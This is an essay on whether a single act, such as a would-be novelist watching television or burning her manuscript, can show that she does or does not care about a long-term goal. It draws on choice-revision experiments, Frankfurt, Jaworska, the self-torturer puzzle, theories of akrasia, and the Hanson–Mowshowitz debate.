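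The remaining subjects in each row did both or made changes that still broke the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation as a mistaken lottery choice when the subject changes the choice and keeps the rule, which happened in 47 per cent of conflicts. Subjects were probably not just giving way to the rule on the screen, because the bottom row shows that they dropped the opposite rules more often than they obeyed them. The conflicts that subjects left unresolved are harder to interpret, and subjects probably left some because they were tired. In a version where choosing for oneself cost a dollar, subjects left a third of their first conflicts unresolved but nearly two thirds of their last.

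Without stating any rules, Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments. They presented mathematically the same decision in several ways. For example, a student might see a gamble that unfolds in two stages, and later the same gamble with the final odds already worked out. When a student's answers differed, the researchers showed both on screen and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. They did the same with some pairs of answers that already agreed. Among the 237 who came back for a second session a few weeks later, students revised inconsistent answers to agree 46.0 per cent of the time, but changed answers that already agreed only 1.9 per cent of the time.

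The students had several chances to revise in each session. The returning students showed 22.4 per cent of the possible inconsistencies at the start and 8.4 per cent at the end. Circular rankings fell from 38.1 per cent of those possible to 5.3 per cent. One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Some students took more or less risk at a later decision depending on whether they had turned down a safe investment to get there, and this was about as common at the end (14.2 per cent) as at the start (13.9 per cent). These students seem to have treated what they had given up as a real consideration.

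Reflection made the students more consistent without clearly changing their willingness to take risks. Their revisions leaned slightly towards the riskier options. But when Benjamin and colleagues modelled the choices as a stable attitude to risk plus random error, the average attitude hardly changed, while the variance of the error fell by about 70 per cent. Under this model, students had tended to prefer the risky options all along and had sometimes picked the safe ones by mistake. The conclusion depends on the model being right, and it comes from students of about 21 who were imagining life after 65.

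### Replications and a rival design

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the Ohio data one rule at a time, asking whether subjects were more likely to change their choices to fit each rule than to fit its opposite. They found a reliable difference for only two of the six rules, the one about losing an option and the one against circular rankings. This does not refute the other four. Subjects changed their choices to fit "choose the same way every time" in 79 per cent of conflicts, but only 5 per cent of subjects had accepted its opposite, so there was very little data to compare that figure with. The result for the rule about mixing lotteries is harder to attribute to a lack of data, because Nielsen and Rehbeck had tested that rule again online with 500 people, who changed their choices to fit the rule and its opposite equally often, 31 per cent of the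 time.

Bayle and colleagues ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans on the rule about losing an option. On average, people who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected 21 per cent of their violations, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The original Ohio experiment found a difference in the same direction, but its figures on the same measure were higher, at 71 and 17 per cent. About half of the online participants had also accepted the opposite rule, which suggests that many were not paying close attention.

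Savage had broken the rule about mixing lotteries, which decision theorists call independence. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for and against the rule, and many kept violating it. Humphrey and Kruse got the same result with larger samples in 2024 and 2025. Bayle and colleagues conclude that people who break the rule are probably rejecting it, but also suggest that it may be too complicated for people to notice that they have broken it. If someone doesn't revise their choice, either explanation could be true, and the two would have opposite implications for what the person prefers.

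The Cornell study gives some support to the second explanation. Benjamin and colleagues broke independence into simpler parts, and students moved towards most of them. On the two-stage gambles, for example, inconsistencies fell from 26.1 to 8.9 per cent. But the students never saw a case for being inconsistent, an omission that Benjamin and colleagues also criticise in the Ohio experiment. A rule can seem more convincing when nobody mentions what one might lose by following it.

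Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, tried to put such reasons in view. They left out the absurd opposite rules, which might make the standard ones look good, and let participants revisit all the relevant choices whether or not there was a conflict. They also chose lotteries that people might have a reason to choose "wrongly". In this one, a random draw decides which column pays:

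| Chance of each column | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20 per cent chance of 30 euros. Lottery 1 gives a 42 per cent chance of 9 euros and Lottery 2 only 38 per cent, so by the last rule in the Ohio table everyone should take Lottery 1. But anyone who takes it has a 20 per cent chance of landing in the last column, where they get nothing and know that Lottery 2 would have paid 30 euros. A person who hates that kind of regret might choose Lottery 2, knowing that its odds are worse.

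Herweg and colleagues called a violation intentional if the participant kept the choice and ended up not endorsing the rule, and a mistake if the participant changed the choice and endorsed the rule. About 70 per cent of the violations they could classify were intentional. Intentional violations clearly outnumbered mistakes for each of the four rules except the one that favours Lottery 1.

Many people do seem to regard some of their inconsistencies as mistakes, particularly circular rankings and choices swayed by a useless extra option. How many people do so depends on what the experimenter shows them. None of these experiments involved a goal like Nadia's. Nielsen and Rehbeck say their method could test consistency over time, which for Nadia would mean seeing Monday's plan next to Tuesday's choice and deciding which, if either, to change.

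### Whether reflection has a single outcome

If the result of reflection depends on how people reflect, there may be no single ranking to find. The Cornell students' inconsistencies were still falling after four rounds of revision in each of two sessions, and Benjamin and colleagues do not know where the decline would have stopped. The students' final choices in the two sessions matched 72.2 per cent of the time, up from 68.1 per cent for their first choices. This is evidence of slight movement towards a common set of preferences.

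The students' explanations are also ambiguous. When they revised an inconsistent answer, 45.7 per cent said they had made a mistake at first, and 38.4 per cent said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take this second answer as a sign that deliberation helped people understand their preferences, but it could equally mean that the experiment gave them new ones.

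Different ways of reflecting can also lead to different conclusions. In research that Benjamin and colleagues review, writing down reasons before choosing made people less sensitive to whether a problem was about lives saved or lives lost. But writing down reasons is also known to make people worse at some tasks, including decisions that depend on feelings. A novelist who has to justify every evening's work in writing might well persuade herself to give up on a good book. Judging arguments and making a choice are both forms of reflection, but they gave different results in one of Slovic and Tversky's experiments. Participants found the argument against independence more convincing, yet in one of the two problems most of them chose as independence requires.

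I think the best reply is to stop requiring a complete ranking. If Nadia favours the novel after a weekend alone, after a long talk with a friend and after a month's break from writing, it hardly matters that some stranger form of reflection might have turned her against it. If those methods lead her to different conclusions, she may have no settled preference yet. People seem willing to accept this about themselves. When Cornell students declined to resolve a circular ranking, the most common reason they gave was that they didn't know which option they preferred.

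### Social pressure and flattering answers

A person can hold a settled view that is not their own. Families, churches and armies reward people for endorsing some things and punish them for wanting others, and a person who grows up under such threats may come to endorse what others demand. Some people who were taught as children that sex is dirty sincerely condemn their own desires, even after they marry and everyone around them approves. If asked to reflect, they might report what they were taught. On this view, the lapses they regret could be better evidence of what they want than the principles they broke.

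This is a serious problem for anyone who treats reflection as decisive, but it does not show that the lapse is authentic. Other people shape urges as well as principles, and some people take up smoking to fit in. Learning a value from others does not discredit it either, since people learn most of their values that way. The important question seems to be whether the person would keep the view if the threat went away and they understood how they had come by it. Nadia could ask herself whether she would still want to write if her literary friends would never find out. That would expose a wish to impress them, but it might not expose a fear she has carried since childhood, which could persist even if they never knew.

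People may also know what they want but give a more flattering answer. A smoker who says he wants to quit may mainly want to avoid a scolding. Nielsen and Rehbeck reduced this problem by making subjects' real payments depend on the rules they accepted. Edelman would ask for details, because someone who really tries to be open with friends should be able to recall recent chances to be open, including some they let pass. If Nadia is as absorbed in the novel as she claims, she should be able to say what she noticed this week that might go into it. Such checks are better at catching careless boasting than self-deception. Combining self-reports with behaviour statistically is a further task.

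Experimenters also exert a little social pressure. Benjamin and colleagues regret telling students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" another in the next, because the word suggests an error. Only about 1 per cent of the students' explanations for revising were that they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, though people may not notice or admit doing this.

### The rational self underneath

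Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a deeper objection in 2016. They argued that there is no reason to assume that removing the errors from people's choices would leave a consistent ranking. Economists who try to remove those errors, in their view, implicitly picture a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences inside a psychological shell that distorts them, but psychologists have not found such an agent.

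Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Each dessert looked more appealing when it was closer, and the customer need not have believed anything false or reasoned badly on either day. An economist who wants to know which dessert the customer "really" prefers therefore can't find out by correcting the customer's reasoning, because there may have been no reasoning to correct.

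Fanciullo adds that even if we could work out what a perfectly rational Nadia would want, the actual Nadia might be indifferent to getting it, or upset by it, because the two could have quite different interests. He also points out that a perfectly rational person might prefer to suffer some harm in place of someone else, so even error-free preferences do not always match what is good for the person who has them.

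Hausman defended the economists in a 2016 reply that Benjamin and colleagues quote. He thought economists could usefully attribute a latent preference to someone without supposing that it exists inside that person. He saw the attribution as a proposed account of what matters most to an actual person, "which the agent can affirm or dispute". He acknowledged that this would be little help if nobody could learn about such preferences from what people do. Benjamin and colleagues offer their revision procedure as one way to learn about them.

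Hausman's reply works better for reflective preferences than for latent ones. If the customer can dispute the economist's account, the customer's considered answer settles the matter, and the customer may answer that it depends on the day. An economist who needs a single consistent ranking would then have to add something to what the customer endorses. Nadia can have a reflective preference about her novel without having an inner rational agent. She only needs to be able to think about it and reach a view she is prepared to stand by.

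## Caring about a long-term goal, and whether one act can conflict with it

Caring about a goal takes more than concluding that it is worthwhile. After her weekend of thinking, Nadia might conclude that finishing the novel would be better than giving it up, and then never think about it again. People who care about something also make time for it, worry about it and mind when it goes badly. Philosophers disagree about which of these is essential, and so about whether Nadia could still care about the novel after spending a year watching television.

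### Three accounts of caring

Harry Frankfurt distinguished caring from wanting. In an example from Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Reasons of Love*, he wants an ice cream simply for the pleasure of eating it, and it doesn't follow that he cares about eating it. Rousse's *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt* quotes his remark that desire has "no inherent persistence", whereas caring is "inherently prospective". A desire can last only a moment, but someone who cares about a novel looks ahead to how it will turn out and stands to gain or lose depending on the result.

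Frankfurt thought that caring about something consists partly in wanting to desire it, or thinking it important to desire it. As MacIver (2025) points out, a person can therefore care about their work while being too burned out to feel any desire to do it well. Someone who puts on a film out of boredom, on the other hand, wants to watch it but need not care about it. On Tuesday, Nadia could have wanted to watch television without caring much about it, while having no desire to work on the novel she did care about.

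Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, also distinguished having a goal from being moved by a desire. He imagined a sudden urge to kill a son he loves. The urge is real, but he rejects it completely, so killing his son is not one of his goals and the urge gives him no reason to act on it. "What it gives him is a problem", he wrote of a person with a desire, because the person must decide whether to accept the desire as their own. If a rejected desire moves the person to act anyway, they act against their own will. That excuse rarely applies to an evening of television. Nadia probably accepts her wish to rest as a good one, and on Frankfurt's account she can still care about the novel.

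Jaworska (2007) argues in *Caring and Internality* that caring does not require this kind of reflection. She observes that young children and people with Alzheimer's disease can care about things even when they can't examine their own motives. On her view, caring is a pattern of emotions about one thing, such as hope when it is going well, fear when it is in danger and relief when the danger passes. People usually pay attention to the things they have these emotions about. If Nadia cares about the novel, she might notice an odd phrase on the bus and write it down for one of her characters.

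Lukas Gloor sets a more demanding standard by distinguishing life goals from life plans. A life goal is something a person wants for its own sake and pursues strategically. They guard it against changes of heart, pursue it in every part of life and look for better ways to reach it. A life plan can also take years of effort, but the person pursues it less strategically, and often only within a role. Gloor's example is a doctor who cares a great deal about saving lives at the hospital but never asks whether another career, or donations to fight poverty, would save more. He admits that the distinction is blurred, and that even very dedicated people may abandon a life goal if circumstances are bad enough.

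None of these accounts treats one lapse as a sign that Nadia doesn't care. People can keep a commitment, a pattern of feeling or a strategy through an evening off, and a good strategist might even schedule one. A year without writing is harder to judge, because it depends on what else happened that year:

| How Nadia spent the year | Frankfurt | Jaworska | Gloor |
|---|---|---|---|
| She forgot the book and felt nothing when friends mentioned it | Does not care | Does not care | No life goal or life plan |
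| She felt a pang whenever a friend published, and wished the pangs would stop | Probably does not care | Probably cares | No life goal or life plan |
| She was glad she still wanted to write, but never changed her evenings | Probably cares | Cares, if she also had the feelings | A life plan at most |
| She gave away the television, tried mornings, joined a class and failed each time | Cares | Cares | Possibly a life goal |

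Gloor's standard is too strict to be a test of caring in general, and he doesn't offer it as one, since plenty of parents care about their children without looking for more efficient ways to raise them. But it does draw attention to a warning from Gloor that the third Nadia might prefer to overlook: some people who seem to have a life goal are really working to keep up the belief that they care, while they pursue ordinary needs such as comfort or status. Jaworska's account may seem too generous, since it might let someone care for decades without acting on it. She could reply that hope and fear normally move people to act, so years of inaction with nothing in the way would also cast doubt on whether the person feels them.

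### The self-torturer

Present bias explains how someone who values a novel can keep putting it off, but the same thing can happen to a person whose preferences never shift. Quinn, in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990, reprinted 1994), imagined a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through him. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings because the steps are so small. Once a week he may try all the settings, but he must then return to the one he was on and either stay there or move up by one. He can never move back down. Each step up earns him $10,000.

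Every week he has the same good reason to turn the dial, because he gains 10,000 dollars and feels no worse. After 1,000 weeks, or about nineteen years, he has ten million dollars and is in such agony that he would gladly give it all back to return to setting 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes his preferences as a loop, because he prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, yet prefers 0 to 1,000. He has these preferences from the start and can foresee where they lead, so patience and foresight are not enough to break the loop.

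Quinn thought that most of us resemble the self-torturer. One more bite gives us pleasure without noticeably changing how we look, but many bites do change it. Similarly, one evening of television makes no noticeable difference to Nadia's novel, but two thousand would keep her from finishing it. The self-torturer never stops caring about being free of pain. If we watched him turn the dial in the fortieth week, we would be wrong to infer that he didn't mind pain, even though he turned it freely, knew what he was doing and preferred to do it.

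Some philosophers deny that every step can be worth taking. If the harms and benefits of the steps simply add up, and the whole series does more harm than good, then at least one step must do so as well. Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, illustrates this with made-up figures. Each step brings money worth 5 units and increases the total pain by about a third. The tenth step adds about 4.3 units of pain, less than its benefit, but the eleventh adds about 5.8. With these figures, the self-torturer should stop at setting 10, and by setting 16 he is worse off than if he had never begun.

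That leaves the question of how his pain can grow when he feels no difference from one setting to the next. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggested letting him sample the settings many times and describe each one. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 per cent of the time and the next only 96 per cent of the time, which is evidence that the second tends to hurt more. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels at the moment, and that the puzzle remains even if each step hurts very slightly more. Most people would accept a barely noticeable pain for 10,000 dollars, but not a life of agony for any sum. Elson agrees that steps which truly feel identical cause trouble for every view. But even if Elson is right that one of the steps is a mistake, taking it shows that the man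 misjudged where to stop, not that he is indifferent to pain.

### Projects that no single evening decides

Tenenbaum and Raffman think that most human projects have the self-torturer's structure, and their main example happens to be writing a book. They make five claims about it, which apply to Nadia as follows:

- Finishing the novel takes many separate acts of writing.
- Whenever she does write, she could have skipped that session and still finished.
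- On many evenings she would rather do something else, given how unlikely it is that this evening will matter.
- If she did something else on every such evening, she would never finish.
- She would rather write at every opportunity than not write the novel at all.

All five can be true of a person who knows her own mind. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that Nadia must write enough over the whole period to finish the novel acceptably, but that she doesn't have to write on any particular evening. She is only permitted to, even if television would be the better choice for that evening considered alone. If she never writes enough, she is irrational, even though her choice on each evening was not. They call this "top-down irrationality".

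If they are right, even Hare could agree that Nadia can watch television and still care about her novel. He denied that anyone could sincerely accept "I ought to write now" and freely do something else, but caring about the novel does not commit Nadia to that judgement on any particular Tuesday.

Some goals do come down to a single act. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine someone who wants to buy milk on the way home and will pass seven shops that sell it. The person can skip any of the first six, but has to stop at the seventh if they still have no milk. Nadia's novel has no such last chance, so even after she has wasted a hundred evenings, wasting one more doesn't settle whether she will finish it.

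Tenenbaum and Raffman also consider projects in which each act carries a small risk. Suppose each cigarette has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a cancer, independently of the others. A person who smokes twenty a day for forty years smokes 292,000 cigarettes and has about a 95 per cent chance of cancer. If every cigarette is equally pleasant and equally risky, the smoker faces the same choice each time. Standard decision theory then seems to recommend smoking always or never, but Tenenbaum and Raffman think it can be rational to smoke a few and quit. Their argument depends on the choices being identical, and Nadia's evenings differ. Standard decision theory already allows her to write when nothing good is on television and watch when something is.

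Elson's main objection is that vague projects are cases of an ancient puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but if that were always true, five grains would be a heap. He describes a shepherd called John who will gain 200 units of value if he builds a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a trail, before nightfall, which is ten hours away. The cairn needs exactly 15 stones. Each stone takes half an hour to move, and John loses 4 units each time because he misses an episode of his favourite television show. Leaving aside any margin for safety, he should watch television for two and a half hours and then start work, which leaves him with 200 − 60 = 140 units. If he watched for another half-hour, he could not finish the cairn by nightfall.

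If nobody can say exactly how many stones make a cairn, John can tell himself that one stone fewer never matters. Elson answers that one stone must matter at some point, since twenty stones make a cairn and five do not. We can't say which stone, either because there is no fact of the matter or because nobody can know it. On this view, some evening did matter to Nadia's novel, and ordinary decision theory can accommodate her case.

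The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) challenges the example by arguing that it is strange to aim for a result that is good enough in some vague sense, and that goals like writing a book can be achieved to different degrees. A novelist who thinks this way prefers a better book to a worse one. An evening of television then makes her book slightly worse, perhaps because she never revises one scene, and whether the evening is worth that depends on the programme.

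These critics may be right about decision theory, but Nadia's Tuesday can still be compatible with caring. In Elson's version, neither she nor an observer could identify the evening that mattered. In the blog post's version, each evening matters a little, so a person who cared a great deal could still reasonably take one off. The more serious gap in Tenenbaum and Raffman's account is practical. They compare Nadia's position to that of someone who breaks off from writing a memo to browse the web and stops in time to finish, without any special technique, which is little help to a person who doesn't stop. White (2017) finds both their account and the more common advice to make a reasonable plan at the outset and stick to it incomplete in important ways.

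### Patterns, budgets and plans

The psychologist Howard Rachlin, a behaviourist, thought self-control consisted in how a person's acts fit together over time, not in an inner force that wins or loses on a given evening. One refused drink might be part of a sober life or of a pause between two binges, and we can't tell which by examining the refusal more closely. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether Nadia showed self-control on Tuesday unless we know something about the surrounding weeks.

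However, two people can have the same pattern of behaviour for different reasons. A ghostwriter who writes every evening for money may produce as many pages as a novelist who loves her book. Rachlin could reply that their patterns would diverge if the payments stopped. But if the payments never stop, the two writers differ in what they would do without the money, and that sounds more like a fact about their motives than about their behaviour. Nadia also can't easily tell from Rachlin's view what to do tonight, since what she does on one night is compatible with many patterns.

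DesRoches (2020), in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, also emphasizes patterns but grounds them in psychology. His example is Joe, who is committed to his health and must repeatedly choose between fruit and cake. Joe's commitment is a stable attitude that he approves of on reflection and treats as a source of reasons. If he chooses fruit 99 times out of 100, his pattern of eating is still healthy, so his plan contains what DesRoches calls a "budget" for unhealthy choices. DesRoches admits that nobody can say exactly how many unhealthy choices the budget allows. It would be odd if 51 healthy choices out of 100 made the pattern healthy and 49 made it unhealthy.

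Joe can also eat cake because he has reconsidered and given up his commitment, or because he is at a wedding and has set his plan aside for the evening. Otherwise, eating cake is a mistake by his own standards. Nadia's television could be a rest she had allowed for, her first evening after giving up the novel, an exception for the last episode of a series, or a lapse. She has stopped caring about the novel only in the second case, but all four look the same to someone watching through the window.

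DesRoches borrows a test from the philosopher David Gauthier to separate reasonable exceptions from lapses. Joe should ask whether he would be willing to give in to every temptation as strong as this one. Nadia might be willing to skip writing whenever an old friend is in town, which happens twice a year, but not whenever she is slightly tired, which happens every evening. The test lets her judge a single act by the pattern it would belong to, although a person looking for an excuse can always find some reason to treat the current case as special.

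Plans give her another way to do this. Michael Bratman argued that the self-torturer should decide in advance to stop at, say, setting 25, and keep to that decision if he expects to regret changing his mind. At setting 25 he can reasonably predict that going further will lead him to slide all the way to 1,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what would be wrong with stopping at 26 instead, if 26 is also acceptable and he prefers it. For a fully rational person, there may be nothing wrong with it. But Bratman's prediction is probably accurate for Nadia, who has told herself "just tonight" many times before. If she has decided to write on Tuesdays, she breaks her plan by watching television instead, even though the novel alone did not require her to write that evening.

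### Akrasia and weakness of will

People often use "weakness of will" for any failure of this kind, but Nadia can fail by acting against her judgement or by giving up her plan. Davidson's 1970 essay on weakness of will was about judgement. He wanted to reconcile three claims that all seem true:

- If a person judges it better to write than to watch television, she wants to write more than she wants to watch television.
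- If she wants to write more, and believes she is free to do either, she will write if she intentionally does one of them.
- People sometimes intentionally act against their better judgement.

Davidson's solution was to distinguish two kinds of judgement. "All things considered, writing is better" sums up how Nadia's reasons compare. "Television is better", with no such qualification, is the judgement that matches what she does. An akratic person makes the unqualified judgement despite what her reasons support. She is irrational, but she has not contradicted herself, because only the "all things considered" judgement is relative to her reasons.

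In 1999 Richard Holton argued that weakness of will is giving up a resolution too readily, rather than acting against one's current judgement (akrasia). A resolution is an intention that a person forms partly to withstand temptations they expect. Suppose Nadia resolves on Monday to write on Tuesday. By Tuesday evening she has talked herself into believing that rest would do the book more good, so she watches television. She is not akratic, because she is acting on her current judgement, but she is weak-willed if she had no better reason to reconsider than the temptation she had resolved to withstand. If she had come down with flu, it would have been sensible to revise the plan.

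A person can also be akratic and strong-willed at the same time. Suppose Nadia has resolved to write every evening this week, and on Thursday she realises that it would be better, all things considered, to go to her sister's birthday dinner. She stays at home and writes. This is a poor decision by her own judgement, but she has not given up her resolution too easily. An observer who counted the evenings she wrote would record Thursday as a success.

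Calling Nadia akratic or weak-willed normally presupposes that she still cares about the novel. If she had stopped caring, she would have no reason to judge that writing was the better way to spend Tuesday, and so no judgement to act against. And if she gave up her resolution because the book no longer mattered to her, she would just be dropping a plan that had lost its point. Caring isn't always required, since someone might accept that flossing is best and skip it without ever having cared about their teeth. But when Nadia's judgement and resolution both depend on the novel's importance to her, either description implies that she still cares about it.

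For the same reason, her friends can't prove that she cares by calling her weak, because that already assumes she cares. They need some other sign, such as regret on Wednesday or a fresh attempt on Thursday. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a person who consistently plans to save for retirement but, whenever the chance comes, prefers one more trivial indulgence before she starts. She may end up with a very different life from the one she wanted. Her repeated planning makes it natural to say that she wanted that other life.

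### Burning the manuscript

A single act can do more damage to a long-term goal than an evening of television does. Suppose Nadia has worked on her novel for three years and has only one copy, on paper. One quiet afternoon, rested and sober, she burns it, knowing that it is the only copy and that she will never be able to rewrite it. Tenenbaum and Raffman's defence of her Tuesdays doesn't apply here, because it relied on her having plenty of other evenings. To finish the novel, she had to refrain from burning it, just as the person who wanted milk had to stop at the seventh shop.

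The details of the case matter. If she thought there was a copy on her laptop, she made a mistake about the facts. If she burned the pages an hour after a cruel rejection, she may have been overwhelmed by a feeling she would disown the next day. And if she only threw them in the bin, which wouldn't be emptied until Friday, she could still change her mind.

Even with every detail in place, Nadia may have cared about the novel and thought this draft was in its way. Nikolai Gogol burned a draft of the second part of *Dead Souls* in 1845 and then spent years rewriting it. He burned most of the new version in 1852, shortly before he died, but he was fasting and in great religious distress, so he was hardly calm. Nadia can't use this defence if she is sure she will never rewrite the book.

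Nadia may have burned the novel because something else mattered more to her. Perhaps it is recognisably about her sister, who has begged her not to let anyone read it. Burning it then shows that Nadia cared more about her sister's peace of mind than about the book, but she may still have cared about the book a great deal. Tenenbaum and Raffman note that a writer whose beloved is trapped in a burning building probably should not be typing a few more pages. Going to the rescue would not show that the writer was indifferent to literature.

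Nadia might also have burned the novel because she cared about it. If it had made her miserable for three years and was ruining her marriage, she might have wanted to be free of it and seen no other way. On Jaworska's account, she could care about the book as she burned it and grieve for it afterwards. Frankfurt's account makes this harder to say, since she no longer wanted to go on wanting it. But he recognised that a decision may show only what a person intends her will to be, which can differ from what it is. Nadia might find the next morning that she still cared about the novel.

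Nadia has one more defence, based on Davidson's account. His definition of akrasia isn't limited to small matters, so it is logically possible that she burned the manuscript while judging, all things considered, that she should keep it. But this would be strange. We can understand giving in to television because television is pleasant. Unless burning the manuscript offered her something, such as relief or revenge, it is hard to see what she would have been giving in to.

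Suppose none of these defences applies. Nadia made no mistake, felt no pressure, protected nobody, wanted no relief and never regretted it. Then it is hard to see what it could mean to say that she still cared that afternoon about finishing the novel. Frankfurt thought that what a person cares about can make her unable to bring herself to do some acts, which he called "unthinkable", a word that the LessWrong post *Book review* also uses. If burning the book for no reason is unthinkable for anyone who cares about it in the way Nadia claimed to, then her burning it shows that she doesn't care about it in that way.

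One act can therefore conflict with caring about a long-term goal, but an observer who sees only the fire cannot rule out the defences. The observer also cannot tell from the fire whether she cared about the novel during the previous three years, because she may have stopped caring only that morning.

The decisive act can look ordinary to an observer. If a publisher will cancel Nadia's contract at midnight unless she sends the finished manuscript, and she knows that no one else will ever publish it, she can end her chances of getting it published by staying on the sofa as she does on other evenings.

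### One helpful act

One evening of writing doesn't establish that Nadia cares, either. She may have written because the power was out and the television didn't work, or because she wanted to impress someone who was coming to dinner. She may have felt a sudden desire to write that was gone by morning, like Frankfurt's desire for an ice cream. On Gloor's account, she might enjoy thinking of herself as a novelist, and an occasional evening at the desk would let her keep thinking so with little effort.

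Acts that involve more sacrifice or risk are stronger evidence that someone cares about a goal, but they can still have other explanations. If Nadia gives up her job to write, she may care about the novel or she may hate the job. If she runs into a burning house to rescue the manuscript, she evidently wants it badly, but she might want it for the publisher's money. To find out, we would have to see what she does with the free time or the rescued pages.

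It also usually takes much longer to achieve a long-term goal than to destroy it. Nadia can burn her novel in one afternoon. If she saves the manuscript from the fire, she still has several hundred evenings of work left, and on most of them she will be tempted to watch television instead.

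## The argument that people who cared would have acted

After Nadia spends another month watching television, one of her friends loses patience. The library two streets from Nadia's flat has a free quiet room that stays open until ten, and two people she knows have finished writing books there, but she has never used it. The friend says that if Nadia cared about the novel, she would have gone there.

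The friend's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A cheap and effective means to the goal was available to this person.
2. The person knew that.
3. People who care about a goal take the means that they know to be cheap and effective.
4. This person did not take the means.
5. Therefore, this person does not care about the goal.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. The argument starts from something Nadia left undone, and everybody leaves useful things undone all the time, so it is easy to use against anyone.

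Premise 3 is too strong, since present bias or weakness of will can keep people from doing things they value. The friend could say instead that people who care *usually* take such means, but then it follows only that Nadia probably doesn't care.

### Hanson on the distant future

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson used this argument against people who say they care about the distant future. In *For Discount Rates*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he pointed out that we can invest money now for people who will live thousands of years from now. At 2 per cent a year, one dollar grows to about 1.6 × 10^103 dollars after 12,000 years. Even if there is only one chance in a thousand that the recipients will exist and get the money, the expected sum is about 1.6 × 10^100 dollars.

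Hanson asked how anyone who was not "incredibly eager" to invest in this way could claim to care even "the tiniest bit" about those people. Such a strong conclusion requires an enormous return. Nadia's absence from the library shows at most that she values the novel less than the bother of going, so she could still value it somewhat. But if one dollar buys a googol dollars for other people, someone who cares about them even a trillionth as much as about themselves should give up the dollar, at least if the recipients would have any use for so much money.

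Hanson also thought that if many people cared, they would already have bid up the price of helping the far future, so the still-low price suggests that hardly anyone cares. He admitted that the law makes such saving difficult. For example, charities have to spend part of their capital each year, which stops their endowments from growing large. But he thought few people try to remove these barriers because they don't care. He later added that in about half a dozen American states it is apparently cheap to set up a trust that can grow untaxed for centuries.

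Hanson's *How Best Help Distant Future?* (2018) responds to the journalist Charles Mann, who had suggested that people do care about future generations, but that thinking through everything they would have to do to help "freezes thought". It compares two ways of responding to global warming: lobbying for collective action to prevent it, or saving money for others to spend later on whatever problems they turn out to have. Saving takes less thought, because money is useful whatever happens. Both options require trust, either in the government or in the people who will eventually spend the money. At 5 per cent a year, savings grow about 130-fold in one century and 17,000-fold in two, while people's needs become harder to foresee.

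Hanson acknowledged that preventing warming might be cheaper than coping with it later, but thought that over a long enough period the growth of savings would outweigh this advantage. Since people show far more interest in lobbying than in saving, he inferred that they don't care much about the distant future, and that their concern about warming is a cover, perhaps an unconscious one, for other political aims. This version of the argument is harder to answer by appealing to laziness, because people who lobby are already making an effort.

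### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz (2018), in *Inefficient Doesn't Mean Indifferent*, thought this reasoning was perverse. He argued that if people pursue a goal inefficiently, we should conclude that people are inefficient, not that they don't want the goal.

His first example came from another economist, Bryan Caplan. Employers say they want clever staff and look at school records to find them. IQ tests would find clever people cheaply, but employers rarely use them, so, the argument goes, employers must not really value cleverness. Mowshowitz thought most employers don't want cleverness beyond a certain threshold, so he largely agreed with the conclusion, but he denied that it followed from the premises.

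An action that looks easy to an observer may be difficult or risky for the person who has to take it. Giving applicants an IQ test is slightly awkward and carries unknown risks. One of Mowshowitz's readers mentioned discrimination lawsuits, though another replied that, according to Caplan, the evidence doesn't support that fear. Going to the library might be hard for Nadia for a reason her friend hasn't noticed, such as her former husband working at the front desk.

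The person also has to believe that the means will work. As with her evening of television, we can use Nadia's absence from the library to put an upper limit on how much she values the novel only if we know how much she thinks going would help. She may expect the quiet room to help hardly at all, even if her friend expects it to help a great deal.

Mowshowitz thought this was where Hanson's argument failed. Most people doubt that money saved now would help anyone in the far future, since a government might confiscate it or the trustees might waste it. In the comments on *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, a LessWrong post about Hanson's investment, the writer Gwern cited an estimate that 99 per cent of organisations die within a century. At that rate, a fund has one chance in 10^240 of surviving 120 centuries, which far more than cancels growth by a factor of 10^103. A 2 per cent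 annual risk of total loss is enough to cancel 2 per cent annual growth. Even without a disaster, trustees can do badly. According to Gwern, the estate of Wellington R. Burt lost about three quarters of its real value over almost a century of American economic growth.

Another commenter defended Hanson's figure of one in a thousand, arguing that we don't know the yearly risk and that even a small chance of some future legal order making such funds safe dominates the calculation. This is a reasonable reply to Gwern's arithmetic, but it makes premise 2 less plausible, because hardly anyone has thought about the question in this way. One reader of the LessWrong post complained that Hanson assumes everyone already knows an argument that is mostly his own, and then works out why they aren't acting on it. This reader became slightly more interested in such investments after learning of the idea,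 and the post's author said he would set aside money and time for one. He may not have followed through, but ignorance seems to explain at least some of the inaction.

On premise 3, Mowshowitz denied that people look for the best means to their goals at all. He wrote that "people, to a first approximation, don't do things", and especially not things that other people don't usually do. By this standard, never having set up a 12,000-year trust is weak evidence of what a person cares about, while Nadia's never having gone to the library is stronger evidence because her friends go.

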